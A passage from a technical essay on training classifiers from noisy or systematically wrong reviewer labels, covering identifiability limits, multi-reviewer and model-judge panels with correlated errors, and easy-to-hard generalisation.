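Assumptions about the shape of the two factors can separate them. In *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022) prove that the parameters are identifiable if both factors follow logistic curves (smooth S-shaped functions) with different parameters. But the product is the same in either order, so *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (2023) describes the two functions as identifiable only up to swapping them. An analyst would still have to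 decide which curve describes the reviewer and which describes the solutions. Also, nothing about mathematical errors suggests that either curve has to be logistic.

*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) offers a more promising condition. It divides the inputs into groups where all members of the labelled class have the same chance of getting a label, and it requires each group to contain some inputs that certainly belong to that class. Among the hard solutions, flawed ones have a 10% chance of being marked "flawed" and correct ones have none. The highest chance in the group is therefore the reviewer's detection rate for hard flaws. Dividing each solution's chance by that rate gives the right verdict on all 200 hard solutions, even though the reviewer passes 90 of the 100 flawed ones.

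A few mistakes in the other direction do not change this. If the reviewer also rejects 2% of correct solutions, the chance of the label "correct" in the hard group is 0.98 for correct solutions and 0.90 for flawed ones. Reading the error rates off these extremes gives the right values, 2% and 90%. The same procedure fails for the reviewer who misjudges 60% of both correct and flawed hard solutions, because that reviewer is more likely to approve a hard flawed solution than a hard correct one.

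Even for the reviewer who errs in one direction, someone must know which solutions are hard, and the model must be accurate enough to distinguish 0.98 from 0.90. If the supposedly hard group also contains some easy flawed solutions, the estimate for the whole group becomes 91%, which is the reviewer's detection rate on those easy flawed solutions.

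## When does a student still learn the right answers?

Someone who trains a model, or *student*, on a reviewer's verdicts needs it to give correct verdicts, and rarely needs the reviewer's error rates for their own sake. The student can give correct verdicts even when the estimated error rates are wrong. For the reviewer whose error rate rises with difficulty towards that of guessing, the anchor-point method estimated 7% instead of 13.6%, yet all of the student's verdicts were correct.

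### Two worlds with the same labels

The reviewer in the earlier example misjudges 2% of easy solutions and 60% of hard ones. Suppose that in a second world the truth about the hard solutions is reversed, so the 100 that were correct are flawed and the 100 that were flawed are correct. If the reviewer still gives every solution each label with the same probability as before, the error rate on hard solutions is now 40%.

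| Solutions | Chance of the label "correct" | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 easy | 0.98 | correct, 2% error | correct, 2% error |
| 400 easy | 0.02 | flawed, 2% error | flawed, 2% error |
| 100 hard | 0.40 | correct, 60% error | flawed, 40% error |
| 100 hard | 0.60 | flawed, 60% error | correct, 40% error |

A method that learns only from the labels gets the same data in both worlds, however many solutions the reviewer marks. The conditions from the earlier sections don't distinguish the worlds either, because both worlds meet them. Each world has easy anchor points for both classes, and the classes are mutually irreducible. The total noise, which is the sum of the shares of wrong labels in the two piles, is also well below one, at 27.2% in the first world and 19.2% in the second.

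Any verdict a student gives on a hard solution is wrong in exactly one of the two worlds. The student therefore makes at least 200 mistakes across both worlds, which averages to at least 100 per world, or 10% of the 1,000 solutions. This argument is adapted from the two-worlds argument of Im and Grigas.

The argument assumes that nothing the student already knows rules out either world. A student that knows enough mathematics might recognise a gap in a proof, and so reject the world in which that proof is correct. But it would then be relying on its knowledge of mathematics, because the reviewer's labels can't show which world is the real one.

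### Why limiting the total error rate does not help

Menon and colleagues explain that the common assumption that ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x) is less than one at every input is meant to leave some signal to learn from. If the sum were exactly one, the noisy posterior would equal ρ₋(x) whatever the clean posterior was. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) makes the same assumption so that the noisy label stays informative about the true label given the input.

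If truth is determinate, however, the input already fixes the true label, so one of the two error rates is never used. A hard solution that is correct in the first world has ρ₊(x) = 60%. Its ρ₋(x) is the reviewer's error rate if the solution were flawed, which it never is in that world. We can set this unused rate to, say, 10%, which makes the sum 70%. In the second world the same solution is flawed, so ρ₋(x) = 40% and ρ₊(x) is the unused rate. Setting that to 10% makes the sum 50%. The assumption holds in both worlds, so it can't rule out the first.

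The 120% total given earlier for this reviewer's hard solutions is the sum of rates for different solutions. That total would violate the assumption if the student couldn't tell hard correct solutions from hard flawed ones.

### The one-half threshold

A stricter condition does help. Start with the simplest kind of noise, in which every label flips with the same probability ρ, below one half. A classifier with a true error rate of e then disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of

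ρ + (1 − 2ρ) · e.

The classifier with the fewest disagreements therefore also has the fewest true errors. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, describes this as preserving the order of the candidate classifiers, which means the student can ignore the noise.

Menon and colleagues prove that part of this result survives when error rates differ between inputs. They assume that both error rates at x equal f(x), which is always below one half. The identity linking the two posteriors then becomes

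n(x) − ½ = (1 − 2f(x)) · (c(x) − ½).

The factor 1 − 2f(x) is positive, so the two posteriors lie on the same side of one half. The best classifier for the noisy labels is therefore also the best for the true ones. Under determinate truth, only one of the two error rates applies to each solution, so we can set the other equal to it without losing generality. So the result covers every reviewer who is right more often than wrong on each solution, however steeply their errors rise with difficulty.

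A real student only approximates the best classifier. Its *regret* is how much more often it errs than the best classifier would. If the highest error rate on any input is f_max, then

regret on true labels ≤ regret on noisy labels / (1 − 2 · f_max).

For the reviewer whose error rate rises from 7% to 40%, the divisor is 0.2, so a student that falls one percentage point short on the noisy labels may fall five points short on the true ones. The shortfall can grow because a wrong verdict on a hard solution disagrees with the reviewer's label 60% of the time, while the right verdict disagrees 40% of the time. A wrong verdict therefore raises the student's expected error on that solution by 20 percentage points on the noisy labels but by 100 on the true ones. At an error rate of 49%, the bound would allow a shortfall on the true labels fifty times as large as on the noisy ones.

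Ranking imperfect students by their agreement with noisy labels can also put them in the wrong order. Suppose one student misjudges 30 easy solutions and another misjudges 100 hard ones. The first disagrees with this reviewer's labels about 26 more times than a perfect student would, and the second only 20 more times, so the second looks better despite making more than three times as many mistakes.

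If the type of model being trained can represent a perfect student, that student would still fit the noisy labels best. For more limited models, Menon and colleagues cite a theorem by Ghosh and colleagues. Under this theorem, the model that best fits the noisy labels has a true error rate no higher than the best available model's true error rate divided by 1 − 2 · f_max. If the best available model errs on 3% of solutions, the theorem guarantees only an error rate of 15% or less with this reviewer's labels.

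The reviewer's errors also shift any cutoff other than one half. Suppose some solutions are truly ambiguous and a user wants to accept only those with more than a 90% chance of being correct. The matching cutoff on the noisy posterior is 0.9 − 0.8 · f(x), which is 0.884 where the reviewer errs 2% of the time and 0.58 where they err 40% of the time. To apply it, the user would again need to know the error rate for each solution.

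### What happens to the reviewer's errors

With enough data and a sufficiently flexible model, ordinary training teaches the student to give each solution the reviewer's most probable label. If the reviewer mislabels a solution 40% of the time, the student always labels it correctly, but if the reviewer mislabels it 60% of the time, the student always gets it wrong. The table shows how this changes each reviewer's mistakes on the 1,000 solutions.

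| Reviewer | Reviewer's mistakes | Student's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Errors spread evenly | 136 | 0 |
| Errors that rise towards guessing | 136 | 0 |
| Systematic errors (first world) | 136 | 200 |
| Same labels, second world | 96 | 0 |
| Systematic errors in one direction | 136 | 100 |

In the first world the student errs on 20% of solutions, compared with the reviewer's 13.6%. In the second it makes no mistakes, while the reviewer errs on 9.6%. The student's error rate averages 10% over the two worlds, and no method can average less. A student that tossed a coin for each hard solution would also average 10%, with about 100 expected mistakes in each world, but it would need to know which solutions are hard.

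The student trained on systematic errors in one direction is more accurate overall than its reviewer, but worse at catching hidden flaws. The reviewer finds 10 of the 100 hard flawed solutions on average, while the student passes all 100. Systematic errors also occur in practice, as the evaluators of language-model output discussed earlier made them on a sizeable share of wrong answers.

### When the ranking survives

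A student may still rank solutions correctly when many of its verdicts are wrong. Menon and colleagues prove this for *boundary-consistent noise*, which has three conditions:

- A score orders the inputs in the same way as the clean posterior, and the error rates depend only on that score.
- Both error rates rise towards the boundary between the classes and fall on the other side.
- The difference ρ₊ − ρ₋ never increases as the score rises.

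The two rates don't have to be equal. These conditions, together with the limit on the sum of the rates, ensure that the noisy posterior ranks inputs in the same order as the clean one.

The reviewer who errs in one direction meets all three conditions if the unused rates are set to suitable values. This reviewer marks easy flawed solutions "correct" 9% of the time, hard flawed ones 90% of the time and correct ones 98% of the time, so all correct solutions rank above all flawed ones. If someone knows that half of the solutions are correct, the student can accept the top 500 without error. The student must again distinguish 0.90 from 0.98 to do this, and a cutoff of 0.5 would still accept every hard flawed solution.

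The reviewer with systematic errors in both directions can't meet the conditions, whatever values the unused rates take, because hard flawed solutions rank above hard correct ones in the first world.

This model, described earlier, equates hard inputs with borderline ones. It allows a flawed proof to look almost as good as a correct one, but not better, so it poorly describes supervisors who can be misled by a persuasive wrong answer.

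Menon and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten 6s and 7s. They removed images too close to the boundary between the two digits, then flipped the remaining labels with a probability that rose nearer the boundary but never exceeded one half. With 44.6% of the labels flipped, a standard linear method reached 68.7% accuracy. The *Isotron*, which learns a score together with a rising curve that turns the score into a label probability, reached 80.9%. With 16% of the labels flipped, both reached about 99%.

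### Measuring the signal that remains

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, turn the one-half threshold into a measure of how much the labels reveal at each input. With two classes, the *relative signal strength* is

M(x) = (n(x) − ½) / (c(x) − ½), or 0 if this is negative.

The signal compares how clearly the noisy labels favour one class with how clearly the truth does. If the most probable noisy label is wrong, the signal is zero. If the clean posterior is exactly one half, the signal counts as infinite, because both verdicts are equally good. When the truth is determinate, the signal is one minus twice the error rate, or zero if the error rate exceeds one half. For easy solutions with a 2% error rate, it is 0.96. For the hard solutions, it is 0 in the first world and 0.20 in the second.

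With more than two classes, the measure divides the most probable label's lead over each rival by the corresponding lead under the clean posterior, and takes the smallest ratio. For example, if an input certainly belongs to the second of three classes and receives the three labels with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the signal is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3.

Let ε be the share of inputs where the signal is no higher than some level κ. For two classes and n labelled examples, Zhu and colleagues prove two bounds on the excess error:

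- Every method has a worst case of at least ε/2, plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/(κ√n).
- Training that ignores the noise has an excess error of at most ε, plus a similar term that also depends on how flexible the model is.

The upper bound assumes that the type of model can represent the best predictor of the noisy labels.

In the first world, the hard solutions have no signal, so ε is 20%. With unlimited labels, the bounds are therefore 10% and 20%. The lower bound equals the minimum average error over the two worlds, and the upper bound equals the error of the student that follows the reviewer's most probable label. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to whether a method can identify the inputs where the signal is missing. A method that can do this could guess at random on those inputs and be wrong on only half of them.

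In the second world, every solution has a signal of at least 0.20, so the error of a student that ignores the noise approaches zero as the number of labels grows. But the shrinking term is five times as large with a signal of 0.20 as with a perfect signal, so it takes 25 times as many labels to compensate.

Nobody can calculate ε from the noisy labels alone, because it depends on the true labels. In the two worlds, ε is 20% and zero, even though the data are the same. The bounds describe the effect of a given amount of systematic error, but measuring that amount requires trusted labels.

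The threshold of one half applies only to two classes. Zhu and colleagues show that if each input has only one true class, label errors don't change the best classifier when the true class is the most common label at every input. With ten classes, almost 90% of the labels could be wrong, provided the errors were spread evenly enough over the nine wrong classes. If all the errors went to a single wrong class, the limit would again be one half.

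### Ignoring the noise in practice

Large neural networks trained directly on noisy labels tend to memorise the mistakes. To avoid this, Zhu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the noisy labels using features from DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. They did not correct for the label errors.

On the human labels of CIFAR-100N, this approach reached 83.2% accuracy, compared with 73.8% for the best of four specialised methods. It also came first on four of the five versions of CIFAR-10N, with about 98.7%. On the noisiest version, where about 40% of labels are wrong, it reached 95.7%, slightly below the 96.3% of the specialised method ProMix. Zhu and colleagues say their approach's accuracy depends entirely on the quality of the features, so DINOv2 probably accounts for much of its lead, rather than ignoring the noise.

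They also trained one linear classifier on the true labels and another on the noisiest labels, and treated the predictions as estimates of the two posteriors. From these, they conjecture that the most probable noisy label is wrong on at most 4% of images. If so, most of the mistakes are on images where the correct label is still the most common, which would explain why ignoring the noise works so well here. The estimate depends on how well the two linear models fit, and CIFAR-10 shows everyday objects that most people can recognise.

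Later experiments show that good features aren't enough by themselves. Li and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Small-Loss*, trained a linear classifier on DINOv2 features of skin lesions from eight diagnostic categories. When they replaced 40% of the labels at random, its average accuracy across the categories fell from 62.2% to 40.9%. A method designed to resist noisy labels reached 55.6%.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, found an even larger drop with only 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and features from a different network, EfficientNet-B0. With 40% of labels wrong, the accuracy of a linear classifier on default settings fell from 88.8% to 49.0%. When they set aside 1,000 correctly labelled images and used them to choose how strongly to penalise complex solutions, accuracy recovered to 85.9%.

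Both experiments spread the errors at random over the wrong classes, so the correct label remained the most common one for every image. According to the theory, a flexible enough student with enough data would learn the correct labels despite this noise, so these losses come from overfitting and limited models. Neither experiment tests a supervisor who is usually wrong on hard inputs. In that case, more data would only make the student reproduce the wrong answers on those inputs more reliably.

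## Do several reviewers solve the problem?

We can't tell from one reviewer's labels whether the reviewer misjudges 60% of hard solutions, or misjudges 40% and the correct and incorrect solutions are swapped. An obvious remedy is to have several people check each solution. If they make mistakes independently, we can work out how often they err from how often they agree, and a majority vote removes most of the errors.

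### The three-label theorem

Liu and colleagues prove that three labels per input are enough to identify its transition matrix and that two are not. The three labels must come from the same matrix, be independent of each other given the input and its true class, and be informative.

Counting the unknowns helps to explain the figure of three labels per input. With two classes, the three unknowns are the clean posterior and the two error rates. One label per input gives only the chance that the label is positive. A second label adds the chance that both are positive, and a third adds the chance that all three are.

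Liu and colleagues give two explanations that two labels cannot distinguish. In one, the clean posterior is 0.7 and the supervisor errs on 20% of both classes. In the other, the clean posterior is 0.8 and the supervisor errs on 24.2% of positives and 7% of negatives. Under either explanation, one label is positive about 62% of the time and two labels are both positive about 46% of the time. But three labels would all be positive 36.1% of the time under the first and 34.8% under the second, so a third label would distinguish them, given enough data.

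The proof relies on a theorem that Joseph Kruskal published in the 1970s, because having as many equations as unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique solution. The *Kruskal rank* of a matrix is the largest number r such that, in every set of r rows, no row is a weighted sum of the others. With K classes and p labels, the Kruskal ranks of the labels' matrices must add up to at least 2K + p − 1. An informative label's matrix has the full rank of K. Three such labels therefore give a total of 3K, which meets the requirement of 2K + 2 whenever there are at least two classes. Two labels give only 2K, one less than the required 2K + 1. With two classes, a label is informative unless ρ₊ + ρ₋ equals one.

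*Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) drops the requirement that labels be informative and finds that C classes then need 2C − 1 labels per input. That is still three labels for two classes, but 19 for ten classes and 1,999 for a thousand.

### Solutions with one definite answer

Kruskal's theorem assumes that every class has a positive probability. This assumption fails for a single solution whose true class is determinate, because every other class then has probability zero. That alone would do no harm, because we would only be unable to learn from the reviews an error rate that never applies to that solution.

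The larger problem is that the labels on one such solution behave like tosses of the same biased coin. If each reviewer calls the solution "correct" with probability 0.6, three reviewers all do so with probability 0.216, and the chance of every other pattern also follows from the 0.6. Adding reviewers gives a more precise estimate of that probability, but it can't show whether the solution is flawed and reviewers err 60% of the time, or it is correct and they err 40% of the time.

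Even when both classes are possible, the theorem identifies the matrix only up to swapping the class names. Nguyen and colleagues call this "of no concern" in practice, since a suitable constraint on the parameters selects one version. The natural constraint is that labels are right more often than wrong, but we don't know whether that is true for hard solutions.

### Pooling easy and hard solutions

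In practice, analysts rarely estimate a separate matrix for each input. Dawid and Skene's 1979 model, the classic one for crowdsourced labels, uses one matrix per reviewer for all inputs and assumes that reviewers err independently given the true class. Pooling the inputs ensures that both classes occur, but the independence assumption then fails if reviewers find the same solutions hard.

Suppose three reviewers, working without conferring, each misjudge 2% of easy solutions and 60% of hard ones. Their errors are independent on any given solution but correlated across the whole set, because one reviewer's mistake is a sign that the solution is hard and that the others have probably misjudged it too. All three are wrong on 4.3% of solutions, and the majority is wrong on 13.1%. If their errors were independent given the class, these figures would be 0.25% and 5.0%.

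The table shows the expected number of majority-vote mistakes on the 1,000 solutions for panels of identical reviewers.

| Reviewers | One | Three | Nine | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors spread evenly | 136 | 50 | 4 | 0 |
| Errors that rise towards guessing | 136 | 82 | 53 | 0 |
| Systematic errors | 136 | 131 | 147 | 200 |
| Systematic errors in one direction | 136 | 107 | 100 | 100 |

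A very large panel makes the same mistakes as a student trained on unlimited data labelled by one reviewer, because both choose the most probable label. For the reviewers with systematic errors in both directions, a panel of nine is worse than a panel of three, which is only slightly better than a single reviewer.

The table assumes that all reviewers find the same solutions hard. If each reviewer's 200 hard solutions were instead chosen at random from each class, independently of the other reviewers', a majority vote of three would make 50 mistakes. If no solution were hard for more than one reviewer, it would make 15. Each reviewer's error rate is the same in all three cases, so the benefit of a panel depends on how often its members find the same solutions hard.

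An analyst without trusted labels would not notice the overlap. The three reviewers with systematic errors agree on 80.9% of solutions. A model that assumes their labels are independent given the class fits this agreement rate with an error rate of 6.8%, half the true average, and it fits the frequency of every pattern of three labels exactly. According to this model, unanimous verdicts are wrong 0.04% of the time and the majority is wrong on 13 solutions, but the true figures are 5.3% and 131.

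### Three labels on photographs

CIFAR-10N has labels from three workers for each of its 50,000 photographs, so it can be used to test whether real people's errors are independent. In the data from Wei and colleagues, at least one worker was wrong on 40.21% of images, so all three were right on 59.8%. If their errors were independent, overall error rates of 17.2%, 18.1% and 17.6% would make all three right on 55.8%. The workers' accuracy varied between the ten batches in which the labels were collected, but using each batch's own error rates raises the expected share only to 56.1%.

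Majority voting lowered the error rate to 9.0%. If errors were independent, the rate would be at most 8.3%, the chance that at least two of the three labels are wrong. Errors therefore cluster on certain images, but only mildly. Some of the clustering may come from differences between classes rather than hard images within a class.

Unanimous verdicts were very reliable. The three workers agreed on 60.27% of images and were wrong on about 240 of those, which is about 0.5% of all images and less than 1% of the unanimous verdicts. For pictures of everyday objects, three ordinary workers are a good substitute for an expert.

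This is weak evidence about tasks that need expertise, where a whole panel may lack the knowledge to see a mistake. In trials before the main data collection, Wei and colleagues found that even moving from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 made combining three workers' labels less effective at reducing errors. They also noted that many workers lacked the biological knowledge to tell apart classes such as oaks, palms and pines.

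### Neighbours as extra reviewers

Reviewing every input three times costs three times as much as reviewing it once. Zhu, Song and Liu (2021), in *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels*, avoid this cost by using the labels of similar inputs. They require each input and its two nearest neighbours to share a true class, so that the neighbours' labels can replace the second and third reviews.

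Their method counts how often single labels, pairs and triples take each combination of values, and finds the matrix that explains those frequencies. For example, with error rates e₁ and e₂ and a share p₁ of inputs in class 1,

P(all three labels are 1) = p₁ · (1 − e₁)³ + (1 − p₁) · e₂³.

Unlike anchor-point methods, this approach uses every input with suitable neighbours and doesn't require knowing which class a group of neighbours belongs to. Liu and colleagues report that more than 99% of images had suitable neighbours when the features came from a network trained on true labels, and about 80% did when the network was trained on noisy labels.

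The main version of the method assumes class-level noise and independent labels within each trio. Its estimate for the reviewer with systematic errors depends on whether the features reflect difficulty. If they do, so that a hard solution's neighbours are also hard, the trio behaves like three reviewers of one solution and the estimated error rate is again 6.8%. If the features don't reflect difficulty, the neighbours are a random sample of their class and the estimate is the correct average, 13.6%. This improves on the anchor-point method's 2%, but correcting every label with the average still leaves all 200 hard verdicts wrong.

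Clusterability is doubtful for hard solutions, as it was for anchor hallucination. If a flawed proof's two neighbours are correct, the three labels belong to proofs from two classes instead of one.

Nguyen and colleagues also use neighbours, to avoid collecting all 2C − 1 labels. They estimate the probability of each label from an input and its neighbours, then generate as many additional labels as the theorem requires. But these labels contain no new judgments, so if the reviewer tends to pass a group of similar flawed solutions, the generated labels will mark them as correct too.

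### Modelling difficulty

The Dawid–Skene model does not account for some inputs being harder than others. *Whose Vote Should Count More*, by Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, introduces a model that jointly infers each image's label and difficulty and each labeller's expertise. The model outperformed majority voting on simulated and real data.

Models of this type usually describe the chance that labeller i is right about item j by a logistic curve such as

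1 / (1 + e^(−αᵢ · βⱼ)),

where αᵢ is the labeller's expertise and βⱼ, which is never negative, falls towards zero as the item gets harder. A labeller with positive expertise is therefore right at least half the time on every item, and merely guesses on the hardest.

This model suits reviewers whose error rates rise towards chance as solutions get harder. With enough labels, it would give more weight to the better reviewers on hard solutions. But it can't represent a reviewer who is right about easy solutions and usually wrong about hard ones. If 60% of reviewers pass a flawed solution, the model classifies it as correct but hard.

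Whitehill and colleagues report that their method also withstands adversarial labellers. In the logistic model, such a labeller has negative expertise and is more likely to be wrong than right on every item. The method can detect these labellers because they disagree with the others on easy items. Reviewers who share a misconception about hard solutions agree with everyone on the easy ones, so the method has no way to detect them.

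*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) cites another approach, by Nguyen, Ibrahim and Fu, which treats inputs with unusual error patterns as outliers and uses several annotators to make the model identifiable. This seems most promising when one matrix per annotator describes nearly all inputs. In the running example, a fifth of the solutions would be outliers. Detecting them would show the analyst where not to trust the reviewers but would not supply the right verdicts.

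### Medical tests without a gold standard

Doctors face a similar problem when no test shows for certain whether a patient has a disease. Statisticians then often estimate the error rates of several imperfect tests from how often the tests agree. They use a *latent class model*, in which the latent (unobserved) class is whether the patient has the disease.

*Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives formulas for the simplest case, three tests that err independently given the patient's true status. It concludes that the estimators "clearly have no basis" when that assumption fails. Researchers have therefore developed models that allow dependence between tests. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) studies such models in simulations.

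But someone has to choose the form of the dependence. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) found that the estimates are sensitive to this choice and that competing models are nearly impossible to tell apart, according to a summary from the NIH, the US government's medical research agency.

The three reviewers with systematic errors illustrate this. Each explanation in the table predicts exactly the same frequency for every pattern of three labels.

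| Explanation | Average error rate | Majority-vote mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| One error rate, 6.8%, for all solutions | 6.8% | 13 |
| 2% on easy solutions, 40% on hard ones | 9.6% | 71 |
| 2% on easy solutions, 60% on hard ones | 13.6% | 131 |

A fourth reviewer would rule out the first explanation. That explanation predicts two-against-two splits on 2.4% of solutions, but they would occur on 7.1%. Adding more reviewers, however many, would not distinguish between the other two explanations, which are the two worlds from the earlier argument.

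Albert and Dodd's follow-up work addresses this problem. According to the NIH summary, once researchers know the true status of even a small percentage of patients, the estimates are no longer very sensitive to the assumed dependence. With trusted labels for 100 randomly chosen solutions, an analyst would expect to find about 1, 7 or 13 majority-vote mistakes under the three explanations, respectively. A sample of that size would probably be enough to rule out the first explanation if it were false, but distinguishing 7 from 13 reliably would take a larger one. The trusted labels also have to be right on the hard solutions.

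### Panels of model judges

Developers increasingly use language models to judge other models' output, often several at once, in the hope that different models make different mistakes. Recent studies measure how far this is true. They summarise a panel of k judges by its *effective sample size*,

k / (1 + (k − 1) · r),

where r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If the errors are independent, a panel of nine counts as nine judges. If they always coincide, it counts as one. The figure describes how much independent information the panel holds, and doesn't directly predict the accuracy of its majority vote.

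Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer was the majority verdict of 100 people. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time.

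The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, and its best member's was 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even with access to the right answers, the Dawid–Skene model and accuracy-weighted votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges. Human annotators were less alike than the models, with effective sample sizes of 4.0 to 5.8 on the three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models.

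Kohli chose many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be defensible answers to ambiguous questions. But the effective sample size was also only 2.0 on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses. Kohli also cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, in which models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks.

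More capable judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench:

| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Effective sample size | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
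| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five small open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three strong judges come from different companies, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Voting improved on their average accuracy by only about one point. On a second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, while the average judge was right 71% of the time. Adding the five small open models to the six frontier judges raised the majority's accuracy on RewardBench from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three strong judges alone did better. The panel with the largest effective sample size is therefore not always the most accurate.

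Shared difficulty alone could produce correlations of this size. The imaginary reviewers who misjudge 2% of easy solutions and 60% of hard ones have an error correlation of 0.46, although they never influence each other. If they made no mistakes on easy solutions, the correlation would rise to 0.55. Judges that improve only on easy inputs would therefore become more accurate, but their errors would become more correlated.

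Both studies argue that difficulty explains little of the correlation they found. In Kohli's simulations, difficulty accounts for only 6.8% of the accuracy gap on the main dataset, or 13.5% with finer categories. Hossain and colleagues find that adjusting for difficulty leaves the correlation between frontier judges almost unchanged on RewardBench. But Kohli measures difficulty by human disagreement, and Hossain and colleagues measure it by the errors of the small open models. Those errors have a correlation of only 0.07 with the frontier judges' errors, so they are a poor measure of which inputs are hard for the frontier judges. Neither study rules out that the judges err together because the same inputs are hard for all of them.

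Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' accuracy, detect shared errors and choose a voting rule. In their experiments, the correlation sometimes fell while the majority vote became less reliable, because the errors were concentrated in a subgroup of judges. A low correlation is therefore not enough to show that a panel is reliable.

### Disagreement as a warning

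A panel may help to find hard solutions even if it can't correct the verdicts on them. Three reviewers with systematic errors in both directions disagree on 72% of hard solutions and 6% of easy ones. Setting aside every split verdict would catch about 144 of the 200 hard solutions, along with 47 easy ones. The panel is unanimous on the other 56 hard solutions, and it is wrong about 43 of them.

This works much less well for reviewers who pass whatever looks sound. They disagree on about 155 solutions, but only 27 of these are hard and flawed. Most of the rest are easy flawed solutions that one or two reviewers happened to miss. The panel unanimously approves nearly all of the other 73 hard flawed solutions.

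## Does it help to supervise only the easy inputs?

When reviewers make the same mistakes on hard solutions, adding more reviewers doesn't help much. Another option is to discard the labels on hard solutions, train a student on the easy ones, and rely on it to judge the hard ones. Researchers call this *easy-to-hard generalisation*. It is most promising when the student is more capable than the reviewer. Such a student might already be able to recognise a flawed proof, and only need to learn that the reviewer wants it to do so.

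### What the easy labels leave open

The reviewer who misjudges 2% of easy solutions and 60% of hard ones makes 136 mistakes on all 1,000 solutions, but only 16 on the 800 easy ones. Without the hard solutions, the training data also meet the conditions from the earlier sections, since every remaining solution has the same error rate and class-level noise therefore holds. The anchor-point method still returns 2%, which is now the right rate for the whole training set, not only its easiest part, and the contamination estimate of 2% is also right.

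The drawback of supervising only easy solutions is that the data contain no evidence about hard ones. Suppose a student must choose between the true rule and a rival rule that gives the same verdicts on easy solutions but not on hard ones. The rival approves every hard solution in the case of the reviewer who errs in one direction, and reverses the true rule's verdict on every hard solution in the case of the other two reviewers in the table. The table shows how many labels each rule contradicts on average.

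| Reviewer | All labels, true rule | All labels, rival rule | Easy labels only, either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that rise towards guessing | 136 | 176 | 56 |
| Systematic errors | 136 | 96 | 16 |
| Systematic errors in one direction | 136 | 56 | 44 |

For the two reviewers with systematic errors, the hard labels favour the wrong rule, so dropping them removes misleading evidence. But when a reviewer's errors rise towards guessing, the hard labels would have led the student to the right rule, and dropping them loses that evidence. In all three cases the easy labels fit both rules equally well, just as the same labels fitted both worlds in the earlier argument.

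A small linear model shows what is missing. Let s be +1 if a solution is sound and −1 if it isn't, and let p be +1 if it looks sound and −1 if it doesn't. On easy solutions s and p are equal. On hard ones, for the reviewer with systematic errors in both directions, they are opposite. The student scores each solution by

a · s + b · p,

and learns the weights a and b from labels coded as +1 for "correct" and −1 for "flawed". The average label of an easy correct solution is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, so the easy labels determine that a + b = 0.96. A hard correct solution scores a − b, which could be positive or negative. Even a reviewer who never made a mistake on easy solutions would leave this open. Whether the student gets hard solutions right therefore depends on how it extends what it has learned, and no assumption about labelling errors can settle that.

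### Training on easy data and testing on hard data

In practice, a student's earlier training may favour one rule over the other. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* with true labels on the easy inputs, so label noise did not affect the results.

One test used chess puzzles, in which the model had to find the first move. Each puzzle has a difficulty rating based on how well people do on it. The researchers trained models on up to 50,000 puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied between 800 and 1300. On puzzles of all ratings taken together, this training improved the models' performance. The models often improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those they had trained on, up to a rating of about 1500 or higher. But on puzzles rated above 2000, they did no better than the same models without this training, and sometimes slightly worse.

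This is a fairly strict test, because the models had already learned from chess games and the untrained versions were a strong baseline. The puzzle ratings measure difficulty for people, and a puzzle that people find easy can be hard for a model.

Results on language tasks were more encouraging. There, Burns and colleagues defined an example's difficulty as the size of the smallest model that consistently got it right. They raised the maximum difficulty of the training examples while keeping their number fixed. Accuracy on the full range of examples generally rose with this maximum, so easy data could not fully replace hard data. Still, large models trained only on easy examples often did well.

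One possible reason for the difference is that large models' original training data probably included many of these language tasks in some form. Burns and colleagues call this *pretraining leakage* and warn that it could make their results too optimistic. Such exposure may not help with judgments that no one has written down.

### Finding the hard inputs

In the running example, we know which 200 solutions are hard. A real reviewer who could always tell when a solution was too hard for them would make few systematic errors, because they could decline to judge it.

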